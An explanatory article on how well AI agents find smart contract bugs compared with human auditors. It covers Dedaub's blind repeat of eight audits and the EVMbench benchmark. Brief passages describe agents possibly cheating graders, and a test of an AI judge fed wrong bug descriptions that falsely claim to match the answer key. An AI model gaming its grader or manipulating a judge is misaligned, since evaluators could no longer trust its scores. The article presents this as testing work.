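# Do AI agents now outperform human security researchers at finding bugs in smart contracts?

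## How people look for bugs in smart contracts, and what outperforming them would mean

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a bank or company in charge. It can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. For example, a contract might lend to anyone who deposits enough collateral, or swap one digital currency for another at a price it computes from its reserves. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of loans, currency exchange and similar services that run on these programs.

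Ethereum is the largest blockchain for smart contract security work. Programmers write most of its contracts in the language Solidity, and a compiler turns the Solidity into bytecode, a string of low-level instructions. Every computer on the network runs the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the software that executes the bytecode. Given the same starting state and the same transactions, they all get the same result, as Peng, Wu and Zhou explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). Several other blockchains, such as Binance Smart Chain, work the same way. Because the results are reproducible, researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment onto a private machine, attack the copy, and see what would have happened to the money.

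Anyone can read the bytecode of a deployed contract (one already running on a public blockchain), because the network needs the code to run it. Many developers also publish the Solidity source so that customers can check it. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, found published source code for 23,500 of 39,000 recently traded tokens on Binance Smart Chain.

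A smart contract's code determines who gets the money it holds, so a single bug can be enough for an attacker to take that money. In most other software, an attacker who exploits a bug still has more work to do before making money from it. Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, had a bug that rounded numbers in the wrong direction. In November 2025, an attacker used it to withdraw more than $120 million of other users' funds.

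Victims rarely get stolen money back because nobody can reverse a transaction. Developers also typically cannot change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues compiled more than 300 breaches of DeFi projects in *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2025) and found an average loss above $20 million. Nearly 80% of the hacks happened within six months of a project's launch. Developers therefore pay people to find flaws before thieves do, and AI agents now compete for the same work.

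### Audits, contests and bounties

An audit is a paid review of one codebase, usually before launch and for a fixed fee. According to Landsman and colleagues, the auditors read the code, run analysis tools on it and execute it in a test environment. They also consider incentives, such as whether a lending contract's collateral rules let a borrower cheat. The developers then fix what the auditors reported, the auditors check the fixes, and the cycle may repeat before the final report.

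Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes eight past audits by the security firm Dedaub. Each took two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days, on code that ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000. The auditors listed the bugs they found, with a severity for each, and judged whether the code was ready to launch.

In an audit contest, many people look for bugs in the same code. On Code4rena, a platform for such contests, the project puts up a prize pool, and anyone who registers may take part, typically for one to three weeks. An average contest has more than 100 researchers. A judge decides which reports are valid and how severe each bug is, and the platform usually publishes the valid reports.

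Zellic, the security firm that owns Code4rena, says 96% of the prize pool goes to people who found high or medium bugs and 4% to the three best reports on minor issues. Zellic estimates that a $60,000 pool usually covers about 3,000 lines of code. But according to Runtime Verification, the blockchain project zkSync put $1.1 million into one contest in 2024, and a single researcher won over $500,000 of it.

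A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who privately reports a valid flaw, with larger payments for more severe bugs. Bounties mostly cover contracts that are already live. Landsman and colleagues found that fixed-fee audit firms carried out over 91% of reviews before launch, while bounty hunters carried out 77% of reviews after launch.

All three arrangements depend on severity ratings, which are less reliable than they look. Under Code4rena's *Severity classifications*, a bug is High if someone could use it to steal or destroy assets. It is Medium if assets are not at direct risk but the contract could stop working properly or leak value under certain conditions. Many audit firms add a Critical level above High. Mansouri counts critical, high and medium bugs as "serious", which is a common cutoff.

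But firms do not share a severity scale. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026), in *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, read 160 reports from 26 leading firms and found that only 26% defined their severity levels. One team may call a flaw Low where another would call it High, and the difference can be expensive. Auditors of Uranium Finance initially gave an arithmetic bug a low rating, and in 2021 an attacker used it to steal about $50 million. Counts of serious bugs from different firms' reports are therefore not quite comparable, whether humans or machines found the bugs.

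### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a test blockchain. Software called a scaffold makes this possible. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model, and repeats until the model stops or time runs out.

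Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a command line, a file editor, a standard toolkit for compiling and testing contracts, and a private copy of the blockchain. Each session could last up to 60 minutes. Much of this setup resembles what a human auditor works with. An agent can suspect a bug in a function, write a test for it, see the test fail, and try something else.

Some scaffolds are general coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode, and the user simply asks them for a security review. Others are built only for security work. The most elaborate ones in Mansouri's test, called "audit factories" there, first map out the project, then search for bugs in several ways at once, and try to prove each bug before reporting it. A claim that "AI" found or missed a bug is therefore about one model in one scaffold, and a different pairing might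 have done better or worse.

### Recall, precision and two imaginary searchers

Suppose a contract contains ten bugs, numbered 1 to 10, and two searchers examine it. Searcher A files 8 reports. Six describe bugs 1 to 6, and the other two are mistaken. Searcher B files 28 reports. Seven describe bugs 3 to 9, and the other 21 are mistaken.

Recall is the share of the bugs that a searcher finds, which is 60% for A and 70% for B. Precision is the share of a searcher's reports that are real bugs, which is 75% (6 of 8) for A and 25% (7 of 28) for B. B has better recall, but someone has to triage its reports, which means checking all 28 and rejecting 21. A developer close to launch might reasonably prefer A.

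Many published scores leave out precision. Peng and colleagues point out that current benchmarks for contract security, including their own, measure only recall and don't penalize false reports, so an agent can report every line that looks odd without lowering its score. Paid work is stricter. Code4rena, for example, reserves the right to suspend people who submit a lot of spam, and specifically mentions "LLM-generated nonsense" in its rules.

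A pooled result counts a bug as found if any of several searchers found it. Together, A and B found bugs 1 to 9, so their pooled recall is 90%, well above what either achieved alone. That figure is fair for a buyer who intends to run and pay for both and triage all 36 reports, but not for a comparison with a single person. Human results need the same caution, because an audit report pools the work of two to four people, and a contest report pools the work of a hundred or more.

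Contamination is the possibility that a model's training data included the answers. If B is an agent whose training data included a public write-up of bugs 7, 8 and 9, its recall is still 70%, but three of its seven finds may come from memorization. Only the other four are good evidence of how B would do on new code.

It is a realistic worry that models have seen the test bugs in training, since contest reports and accounts of famous thefts are public. EVMbench, a benchmark that scores agents on bugs from past Code4rena contests, draws on 40 codebases. By Peng and colleagues' count, about 36 of them come from contests that ended before August 2025, and most of the models in their comparison came out after that date. One remedy is to test a model only on bugs that became public after its knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. Xiao and colleagues therefore report separate results for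 thefts after the cutoff, though they acknowledge that some risk of contamination may remain.

### When the answer key is a human report

The example assumed that somebody knew about all ten bugs, but nobody knows every bug in a real contract. Researchers score agents against an answer key, a list of known bugs, and the easiest way to get one is to use the report that human auditors wrote.

If searcher A is the human team and A's report becomes the key, the key contains bugs 1 to 6 and A scores 6 out of 6. B found four of those six, so B scores 67%, even though B found more real bugs than A. B gets no credit for bugs 7, 8 and 9. If the scorer treats everything outside the key as a false report, B's precision drops from 25% to 14%. Bug 10, which both missed, affects neither score.

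| Answer key | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| All ten real bugs | 60% | 70% |
| A's report (bugs 1–6) | 100% | 67% |
| Both reports together (bugs 1–9) | 67% | 78% |

A gets 100% in the middle row because A is scored against a list of A's own findings. An agent can match that score by finding everything the people found, but it can't exceed it. A benchmark of this kind can therefore show agents catching up with people but not overtaking them, however good the agents become.

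Much of the published evidence scores agents against bugs that humans found. Nethermind, which sells an agent called AuditAgent, reported that the tool's average recall was 30%, meaning that it found 30% of the issues the firm's human auditors had found. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs those auditors missed. EVMbench's answer key also comes from people, in this case contest participants.

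Researchers can fix this by checking the agents' extra reports by hand and adding the real bugs to the answer key. Dedaub did some of this when it had AI agents repeat its eight finished audits. The human reports listed 61 serious bugs, and Mansouri says the agents found 16 that the auditors had missed, 2 of high severity and 14 of medium severity. Counting these, the auditors' recall falls from 100% to 79% (61 of 77). Their true recall may be lower still, because there may be serious bugs that nobody has found yet.

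Contests and bounties avoid much of the trouble because there is no answer key when the search begins. A judge or the developer rules on each report as it arrives, and a bug that only an agent noticed counts as much as any other. The results show who found more bugs, but not how many everyone missed, because there is still no complete list of the bugs in the contract.

### Outperforming whom, and at what

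Outperforming human security researchers could mean doing better than one reviewer, an audit team, or everyone in a contest combined. A tool can meet the lowest of these standards and still fall far short of the highest. When Zellic launched an agent called V12 in 2025, it said that V12 matched or exceeded most junior auditors and some audit firms, but that the best humans were still far ahead of the best AI systems. These claims are compatible, though Zellic has a commercial interest in both because it sells human audits as well as V12.

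One of V12's contest entries shows why it matters whether an agent is compared with individual researchers or with all of them together. The agent found one of only two high-severity bugs reported in that contest. Of the 323 researchers, 69 reported the same bug, so V12 did better on it than nearly four in five of them. But the project would have learned of the bug without V12. An agent can repeatedly beat the typical contestant without finding anything that the contestants as a group miss.

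Paid audits vary in quality too. Landsman and colleagues linked thousands of audit reports to what later happened to DeFi projects, and found that having an audit was not reliably associated with a lower risk of a breach. Bounty programmes and audits by top-tier firms were associated with lower risk. Riskier projects are more likely to order an audit in the first place, which complicates the comparison. The researchers try several statistical corrections for this but acknowledge that none can remove the problem entirely. They also sort firms into tiers by market share, which is a rough proxy for skill. Even so, the result suggests that outperforming the average audit firm may not be much of an achievement.

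Mansouri contrasts bounty hunters, who need to find some serious bug in any project, with auditors, who have to find every bug they can in one particular project. A bounty hunter can skip whatever looks difficult, but an auditor who misses even one bug may leave the project open to theft.

AI agents are well suited to searching for bugs anywhere, because they are cheap to run and can look at a lot of code. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues ran agents in simulation on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5, found two contracts it could exploit, for $3,476 in computing costs. If a human team spent four working days on each contract, the length of Dedaub's shortest audit, the job would take more than 11,000 working days, or about 45 years.

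But the two flaws were together worth only $3,694, and nobody knows how many the agent missed in the rest. The scan is good evidence that an agent can find some bug somewhere, but hardly any evidence that it would find every bug in a given contract, which is what a developer pays an auditor to do.

Many human auditors now use AI in their work. Dedaub's eight audits date from before the firm did so, which means that repeating them compares agents with people working unaided. Sigma Prime's *AI as a force multiplier for security engineers* describes auditors who ask a model to sort a large codebase into riskier and safer zones before they start reading. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared for one review by spending six months having agents build analysis tools for an unusual programming language. The tools then found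 real security flaws.

Some firms no longer audit contracts without AI, so an agent that beats an unaided auditor has not necessarily beaten those firms. A developer deciding whether to skip the human audit needs to know how agents alone compare with auditors who can use the same agents.

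## Eight finished human audits repeated by AI agents

Dedaub's experiment is the most direct comparison so far between audit teams and AI agents working alone. The firm took eight of its own finished audits, had agents audit the same code without the original reports, and compared the two sets of findings. Mansouri presented the experiment at a conference in Mumbai and published it on 27 November 2026.

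### How Dedaub set up the test

Six of the projects used Solidity. One used Move, the language of the Sui blockchain, and one ran on TON, a blockchain with its own programming languages. The auditors' reports listed 61 serious bugs, of which 8 were critical, 14 high and 39 medium.

Dedaub gave the agents the code but no hints and no access to the human auditors' report. It tried many setups. The simplest was a flagship model with one short prompt asking for an audit. Others added checklists, or ran conventional security scanners and had a model sort through the alerts. The most complex were the firm's own multi-step pipelines, the "audit factories".

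An AI matcher compared every agent finding with the human report and paired those that described the same bug. Dedaub's staff also triaged each agent's ten most severe findings per project and checked by hand anything rated medium or above. This manual check let agents get credit for bugs the auditors had missed. EVMbench has no such check, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* acknowledges that the benchmark can't reliably grade the extra issues an agent reports.

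Dedaub ran the experiment in June 2026 and again about four months later. The second run included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What the agents found

The six Solidity projects had 22 serious bugs in total. The median agent setup found 45% of them (about 10) in the second run, up from 23% (about 5) in June. The pooled result rose from 59% (13 bugs) to 73% (16 bugs).

The best purpose-built agent found 60%, up from 40%. This figure is less reliable than the others because Dedaub had re-run its heaviest and highest-scoring pipeline on only four of the six Solidity projects. Those four may have been easier or harder than the other two.

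Most of the improvement came from the models themselves. A plain model with a single prompt found 23% of the Solidity bugs in June and 45% in the second run, more than any pipeline found in June. Mansouri concludes that the gap between plain models and purpose-built agents is closing. It narrowed in relative terms, since the best purpose-built agent found 74% more than a plain model in June and 33% more in the second run, but in percentage points it hardly moved, from 17 to 15.

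Lighter additions seem to help less than a full pipeline. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested audit skills, which are packages of instructions that a general coding agent can load. Detection scores rose by 22.8% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but by only 3.2% for Claude with Opus 4.8. Two other pairings gained 6.4% and 13.9%. All four gains are smaller than the 33% in Dedaub's test, although the two studies used different code and scoring.

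Dedaub's most expensive pipeline cost about $756 in computing per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. It cost at least 34 times as much and found about a third more bugs. It is still cheap next to a manual audit. Sigma Prime, which sells audits, says an AI-only review can cost 10 to 100 times less than a manual one. A developer about to put millions of dollars into a contract would be unlikely to choose the single prompt just to save money.

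Results outside Solidity were mixed. The Move project had 28 of the 61 serious bugs. The agents found 3 of them in June and 9 in the second run, and Mansouri takes the increase as a sign that newer models have had more training on less common languages. Still, 19 of the 28 were missed by every agent. By subtraction, the TON project had 11 serious bugs, and the agents found 7 of them.

Across all eight projects, the agents together found 32 of the 61 bugs (52%). They found a much larger share of the critical bugs (6 of 8) and high-severity bugs (11 of 14) than of the medium-severity ones (15 of 39). Mansouri interprets this to mean that agents catch obvious bugs but miss subtle ones.

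The agents' apparent weakness with medium bugs may partly be a weakness with Move. Of the 29 bugs that no agent found, only 5 were critical or high, which leaves 24 medium. The Move project accounted for 19 of the 29, so at least 14 of its misses must have been medium. More than half of the medium bugs the agents missed therefore came from a single project in an unusual language.

### Counting the misses on both sides

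The auditors have perfect recall when their own report is the answer key. Including the 16 serious bugs that only agents found makes the count fairer. The calculation below is not Mansouri's, but it uses only the counts that Mansouri published.

| Severity | Known bugs | Auditors found | Agents together found | Only auditors found | Only agents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
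| High | 16 | 14 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 53 | 39 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| All serious | 77 | 61 (79%) | 48 (62%) | 29 | 16 |

The human auditors found more bugs than the AI agents at every severity level. Their lead was small for critical and high bugs, though. Of the 24, the auditors found 22 and the agents found 19.

The overall lead is probably real, but it could be due to chance. Of the 45 bugs that only one side found, the split was 29 to 16. If each bug had been equally likely to be found by either side, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. For critical and high bugs the split was 5 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about 45% of the time, so eight audits are too few to show who is better at finding the most dangerous bugs. Both percentages treat the bugs as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because bugs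 in the same project share the same auditors and language.

The auditors' overall lead also depends heavily on the Move project. In the other seven projects, the auditors found 33 serious bugs, and the agents found 23 of those. The agents also found 16 new bugs across all eight projects, but Mansouri doesn't break that total down by project. If at least 11 of them came from the seven projects outside Move, the agents together found more bugs there than the auditors did. An even spread would put 14 there, giving the agents 37 bugs to the auditors' 33. It is therefore quite possible that the pooled agents have already overtaken unaided auditors in Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts, even though they trail in the overall total.

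### Estimating what everyone missed

The code contains more bugs than the 77 known ones. Because the two searches overlap, a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many bugs neither side found. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

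Software researchers borrowed the method to estimate how many errors remain after people have inspected a program, and *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) examined the case of exactly two searchers. Here the auditors are one inspector and the pooled agents are the other. The agents found 48 serious bugs, and the auditors had "marked" 32 of them, or 67%. If the auditors found 67% of all the serious bugs in the code, and this came to 61 bugs, then the total is:

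61 × 48 / 32 ≈ 92

On this estimate about 15 serious bugs escaped everyone, the auditors' true recall was 67%, and that of the pooled agents was 52%.

The true total is probably higher than 92. The simple formula assumes that the two searches are independent, an assumption that *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) aims to remove. If some bugs are easy for everybody, the searches are not independent, and their overlap on the easy bugs makes both look more thorough than they are. For example, a program might have 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and two searchers might each find 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones. Each would find 50 bugs, and about 41 of these would be the same. The formula would then give 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 bugs, when there are really 100.

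Dedaub's data show signs of this. The two sides found most of the same critical and high bugs but few of the same medium ones. Applying the formula to each severity level separately gives 8 critical, between 16 and 17 high, and about 75 medium bugs, for a total of roughly 100. That would leave about 23 undiscovered bugs, nearly all of them medium. Some bugs within each level are also easier to find than others, so even 100 may be too low.

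Errors in matching would push the estimate the other way. If the AI matcher failed to recognize that an agent and an auditor had described the same bug, the true overlap is larger and the total smaller. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) shows that measured overlap can be far off. It compares two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 in six months, and Fuzzilli, which generates test programs automatically, found 37. The overlap in the specific bugs they reported was 25%, but this count tends to underestimate overlap, and dedicated experiments put it at roughly 60%. Dedaub's manual review should have caught some matching errors, but 92 and 100 are both still rough numbers.

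### How fair the comparison is

The total of 48 bugs makes the agents look better than they are individually, because it pools the results of every setup in the experiment. To get all 48, a customer would have to run every setup and triage all the reports. Different models tend to find different bugs, so adding models raises the total quickly. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo ran three models with the same scaffold on the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false reports, Echo had 121 potential issues. Only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's. The models found about 48 issues each on average, so pooling all three gave about two and a half times as many as a single model.

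An audit report also combines findings, but from only two to four people. The typical agent found 45% of the Solidity bugs on its own, compared with 73% for the agents together.

The new bugs narrow that gap. On average, each agent's ten most severe findings per project included 1.1 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. Over eight projects, that is about 9 of the 16 new bugs, so the new bugs did not come only from combining many agents' findings. If they were spread evenly across the projects, a typical agent would have found about 17 serious bugs in the six Solidity projects, 10 from the auditors' list and 7 others. The auditors found 22. This rough estimate mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that a single agent still found fewer serious bugs than an unaided team, though the gap was smaller than the 45% implies.

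Dedaub checked only an agent's top ten findings for bugs that the auditors had missed, so the agents may have found more than 16 such bugs. Lower-ranked findings could still match bugs in the human report. The ten-finding limit matters most for projects with many bugs, such as the one in Move.

Dedaub ran each agent only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs. A second run might have found more or fewer bugs, because language models can give different answers to the same request. One bug changes the result by 1.6 percentage points over all eight projects, and by 4.5 points in Solidity alone.

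A newer model may also have been trained on some of these eight audit reports, if they were among those Dedaub publishes on its website. That would inflate the agents' recall, and perhaps the improvement since June. It wouldn't explain the 16 new bugs, because those weren't in Dedaub's reports.

Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in finding that developers still need them. It also chose the projects, built the strongest pipelines and judged whether its own auditors had missed anything. But it published 16 serious bugs that its auditors had overlooked, which a firm that only wanted to advertise its auditors would not have done.

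The auditors in the experiment worked without AI, though Dedaub's auditors now use it. Mansouri says the results do not measure what auditors and AI achieve together.

### Why Dedaub says an audit is harder than a bounty

Mansouri argues that AI agents cannot audit a smart contract "on their own", because an audit should catch every bug, while earning a bounty requires finding only one.

Dedaub's projects had about ten known serious bugs each. If an agent has a 45% chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, it will find at least one of the ten more than 99% of the time, but it will find all ten only about once in 3,000 attempts. That agent looks very good as a bounty hunter, who needs only one bug, but very poor as an auditor, who should find them all. Real bounties are harder than this calculation suggests, because an audit has usually already missed the bugs that remain in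 a live contract.

OpenAI also observed that agents on EVMbench sometimes stop after finding one issue when the task is to search the whole codebase. This is a serious problem in an audit, though a minor one in a bounty.

Sigma Prime also argues that finding 80% to 90% of the bugs is a dangerous target in blockchain security, because "the missed 10% may be the only part that matters". This is a good reason not to rely on the agents, which together found 62% of the known bugs, but it also applies to the auditors, who found at most 79%. A team with a 79% chance of finding each of ten bugs would find all ten in about one audit in eleven. In these eight projects, the auditors missed two high-severity bugs and the agents missed five critical or high-severity ones. For finding bugs, Sigma Prime's argument is a reason to add more searchers, human or AI, but not a reason to prefer humans.

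The better argument for human auditors rests on the other half of their job, judging whether the code is ready to launch. Dedaub's published scores count bugs and don't cover this judgment. To compare verdicts, agents would have to declare each project safe or unsafe, and someone would have to check whether they were right.

### Similar tests at other firms

No other audit firm seems to have published a blind repeat of its own finished audits in 2026 that counted what both the human auditors and the AI agents missed. Two firms ran related tests in 2025 with older models.

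Nethermind (2025) ran its AuditAgent on 29 small projects, averaging 725 lines of code, after its auditors had finished their manual reviews, to see whether they had missed anything. The tool repeated an average of 30% of the auditors' findings across all severities, and as many as 50% on some projects. It did better on the most serious bugs, repeating 42% of the critical findings and 43% of the high-severity ones. Nethermind also says the tool detected valid issues in 62% of the projects, but gives no total for the bugs that only AuditAgent found, so the two-sided count isn't possible for its audits.

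*Wake Arena* (Gattermayer, Převrátil and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that the audit firm Ackee Blockchain used during three of its audits in late 2025. The agent's scans were part of the audits, so this was not a blind repeat. The agent produced 26 of the 79 findings (33%), including 5 of the 10 critical bugs, none of the 4 high-severity bugs and 2 of the 6 medium-severity bugs. One project, Printr, supplied 19 of these 20 bugs, so the result is close to a single case. The agent also produced five findings in Printr that the human auditors had missed.

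The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 51.4% of all findings, because it combines the 79 findings from the three audits with 94 high-severity bugs from old audit contests, of which the agent found 67%. The relevant figure for private audits is 33%.

A year later, Dedaub's typical agent found 45% of the serious Solidity bugs. The three firms' percentages can't be read as a trend, because Nethermind and Ackee also counted minor findings and each tested a single tool on its own clients' code.

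Zellic's *Introducing V12* reports that its agent "saturates" an internal set of tests made from bugs in the firm's past audits, meaning that V12 scores too well for the tests to measure further improvement. This result is weaker than it sounds because Zellic selected the bugs and so decided how hard the tests were. Dedaub's agents were tested on every finding in the auditors' reports, including the 24 medium-severity bugs that no agent found.

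## A benchmark built from past audit contests

OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, published the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026 with help from the security firm OtterSec. It covers 40 codebases. Most of its bugs come from Code4rena audit contests, and a few come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. Anyone can rerun EVMbench because its makers released the tasks and the grading software, whereas Dedaub ran its test on eight of its own projects and graded the results itself.

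Every bug on the answer key is rated high severity and could cost users money. The benchmark leaves out medium-severity bugs, which agents often missed in Dedaub's audits.

The key has two versions. Reports at launch and most later tests list 120 bugs, but OpenAI's announcement now lists 117. Scores differ slightly between the versions. For example, the best exploitation score is 72.2% in one and 71.0% in the other.

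### What the agent has to do

In detect mode, one of EVMbench's three modes, the agent works on the codebase in a sandbox without internet access. It is told to look only for bugs that could cause users to lose money. It writes an audit report in a single run, without feedback.

For each known bug, another AI model then compares the whole report with a description of the bug and decides whether the agent found it. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a match requires the same underlying flaw, in the same code path, that the same fix would repair. The report can use different terminology from the description.

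The main detection score is recall. A second score adds up the contest prize money for the bugs the agent found, and can depend heavily on a few of them. Dria's *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench* reports that the company's agent, Kai, found bugs worth $74,707. One rounding error in the Wildcat Protocol accounted for $20,252 of that, or 27%.

In patch mode, the agent edits the code to remove the bugs. Afterwards, a prepared attack must fail and the software's original tests must still pass, so an agent can't "fix" a contract by disabling the feature that contains the bug.

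In exploit mode, the agent gets a private blockchain with the vulnerable contracts running on it and tries to drain their funds. The grader replays the agent's transactions and checks where the money went. An agent that takes only part of the funds gets partial credit. OpenAI also attacked its own graders to look for ways an agent might cheat.

### Launch scores

Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the size of each mode and the best score at launch:

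| Mode | Bugs | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Patch | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
| Exploit | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

Exploitation scores had risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 33.3%. In Paradigm's launch statement, *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) wrote that the best models exploited less than 20% of the critical bugs when the project began, and predicted that agents would do a growing share of audits.

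The benchmark's creators concluded that the main obstacle for agents was finding bugs, rather than fixing or exploiting them. The launch scores alone don't establish this, because the modes use different sets of bugs. The 72.2% exploit score is about 17 of 24 bugs, and the 45.6% detection score is about 55 of 120. If the 24 bugs in exploit mode are easier to find than the other 96, agents would score higher in that mode even if exploiting a bug were no easier than finding it. A fair comparison would need detection scores for the same 24 bugs.

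The tasks also differ in how much the agent knows. In exploit mode, it knows that a theft is possible and can check its balance to see whether an attempt worked. In detect mode, it doesn't know how many bugs there are or whether it has found them all. Human auditors have the same difficulty, so detect mode is much closer to an audit than exploit mode is.

Exploit mode is also simpler than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's private blockchain starts without the other contracts that surround a real project, and it sometimes uses mock contracts. When Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 real thefts under stricter conditions, no agent completed a profitable exploit.

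### The re-run in March 2026

Peng and Wu, of Zhejiang University, and Zhou, a co-founder of the security firm BlockSec, suspected that EVMbench's first results depended too much on how the tests were set up. OpenAI and Paradigm had tested 14 configurations, nearly always pairing a model with its own company's scaffold, so a high score could have come from either the model or the scaffold.

Peng and colleagues tested 26 configurations in detect mode and 15 in exploit mode between 28 February and 8 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 again found the most bugs in detect mode, 57 of the 120 (47.5%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which found 45. Two separate teams have now ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, so its lead is probably real.

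Most of the other rankings were unstable, and a model's rank in one mode was a poor guide to its rank in the other:

| Model | Detection score | Rank of 26 | Exploitation score | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 58.3% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 4 | 32.0% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 6 (tied) | 61.1% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 26 | 45.8% | 4 (tied) |

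Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than twice as many bugs as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released three months earlier, but it did worse at exploiting them. Peng and colleagues suggest that detection benefits from a broad understanding of code, and exploitation from precision in building transactions. They may be right, but the drop in exploitation could also be due to chance, because they ran most configurations only once and the two models differed by little more than three of the 24 bugs in exploit mode.

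Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 configurations, changing the scaffold, the amount of reasoning and whether it could use multiple agents. It found between 26 and 35 bugs, depending on the configuration. Because one model's score varied this much, other models that differ by fewer than nine bugs can't be ranked with much confidence.

Part of this variation may come from the scaffold. OpenCode, the open-source scaffold, beat the model companies' own scaffolds in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points (2 to 6 bugs). But if the scaffolds were equally good, one side or the other would win at least five of six comparisons about 22% of the time. Four of the six comparisons also used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. These results are reason enough for testers to control for the scaffold, but they don't establish that OpenCode is better.

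More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Many models have a setting for how much they can reason before they answer. In detect mode, GPT-5.2 found 29 bugs on the lowest setting and 34 on the highest. In exploit mode, it scored 37.5% on the lowest setting, 16.7% on medium and 29.2% on the highest. The differences between the exploit scores again look like noise, because the lowest and highest settings were only two bugs apart and the scores don't fall steadily as reasoning increases. Peng and colleagues, though, suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks.

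There is a larger discrepancy in the scores of OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored 72.2% on exploitation at launch, but at best 49.7% in the re-run, which used the same type of scaffold. On detection, it scored 39.2% on the leaderboard that Dria quotes, but at best 29.2% in the re-run. These drops of 22.5 and 10 points are larger than most of the differences between models.

It isn't clear which figures are more accurate. Peng and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, and acknowledge that such services may not always supply the model they advertise. Some runs also hit a time limit. These problems could have lowered the scores, but a general fault in the setup is unlikely because Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in the re-run than at launch.

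### How reliable the AI judge is

An AI model decides which bugs count as found, so its errors could distort every detection score. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5, the judge that EVMbench uses, along with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They had GPT-5 rewrite the correct description of each of the 120 bugs in different ways.

All three judges accepted all 120 rewrites that changed details but still identified the right bug. GPT-5 accepted 3 of the 120 rewrites that changed the description enough to make it wrong, and the newer judges accepted 1 each. In a third set of 120, the researchers began each wrong description with a claim that it matched the answer key. GPT-5 accepted 4 of these, and the newer judges accepted 1 each.

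Errors at this rate would barely change the scores. If an agent found 57 bugs and missed 63, a judge that wrongly credited 2.5% of the misses would add between one and two bugs to the agent's total, raising its score by about 1.3 percentage points.

Real reports are harder to grade than these examples. An agent may point to the right function but misdescribe the cause, or list several vague problems with the same code. A long report also gives the judge more chances to record a false match. The judge handled clear cases well in the test, but its error rate could be higher on borderline ones.

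### Bugs that may not be bugs

The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) checked part of the benchmark's answer key and concluded that at least four of the bugs listed as high-severity can't be exploited.

According to one entry, an attacker could reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network. OpenZeppelin points out that the signature covers the network's identity, so another network would reject it. A second entry relies on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping around to a huge number. Older versions of Solidity allowed that, but the version used here cancels the transaction. The other two entries describe repeated withdrawals and double refunds, which OpenZeppelin says the contracts' checks prevent.

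If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent loses points for correctly ignoring these four and gains points for wrongly reporting them. Removing the four would leave 116 bugs and change a single score only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6's score would rise from 47.5% to 49.1% (57 of 116) if it had received credit for none of the four, or fall to 45.7% (53 of 116) if it had received credit for all of them.

Rankings are more sensitive to the four wrong entries. Suppose two agents each found 35 of 120 bugs, but one got credit for all four wrong entries and the other for none. With those entries removed, the first would score 26.7% and the second 30.2%, a gap of about 3.4 points. In the re-run by Peng and colleagues, ten of the 26 configurations found between 31 and 35 bugs, so four wrong entries could reorder much of the middle of the table, though they couldn't erase Claude Opus 4.6's 12-bug lead.

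The answer key may contain other errors, because OpenZeppelin reviewed only the audits dated after August 2025, which cover roughly 4 of the 40 codebases by Peng and colleagues' count. The error rate in those audits can't be extrapolated to the rest of the key, because all four disputed entries come from the Tempo code, whereas most of the other bugs come from contests in which a judge ruled on each report. The drop from 120 bugs to 117 might reflect corrections, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which bugs it removed or why.

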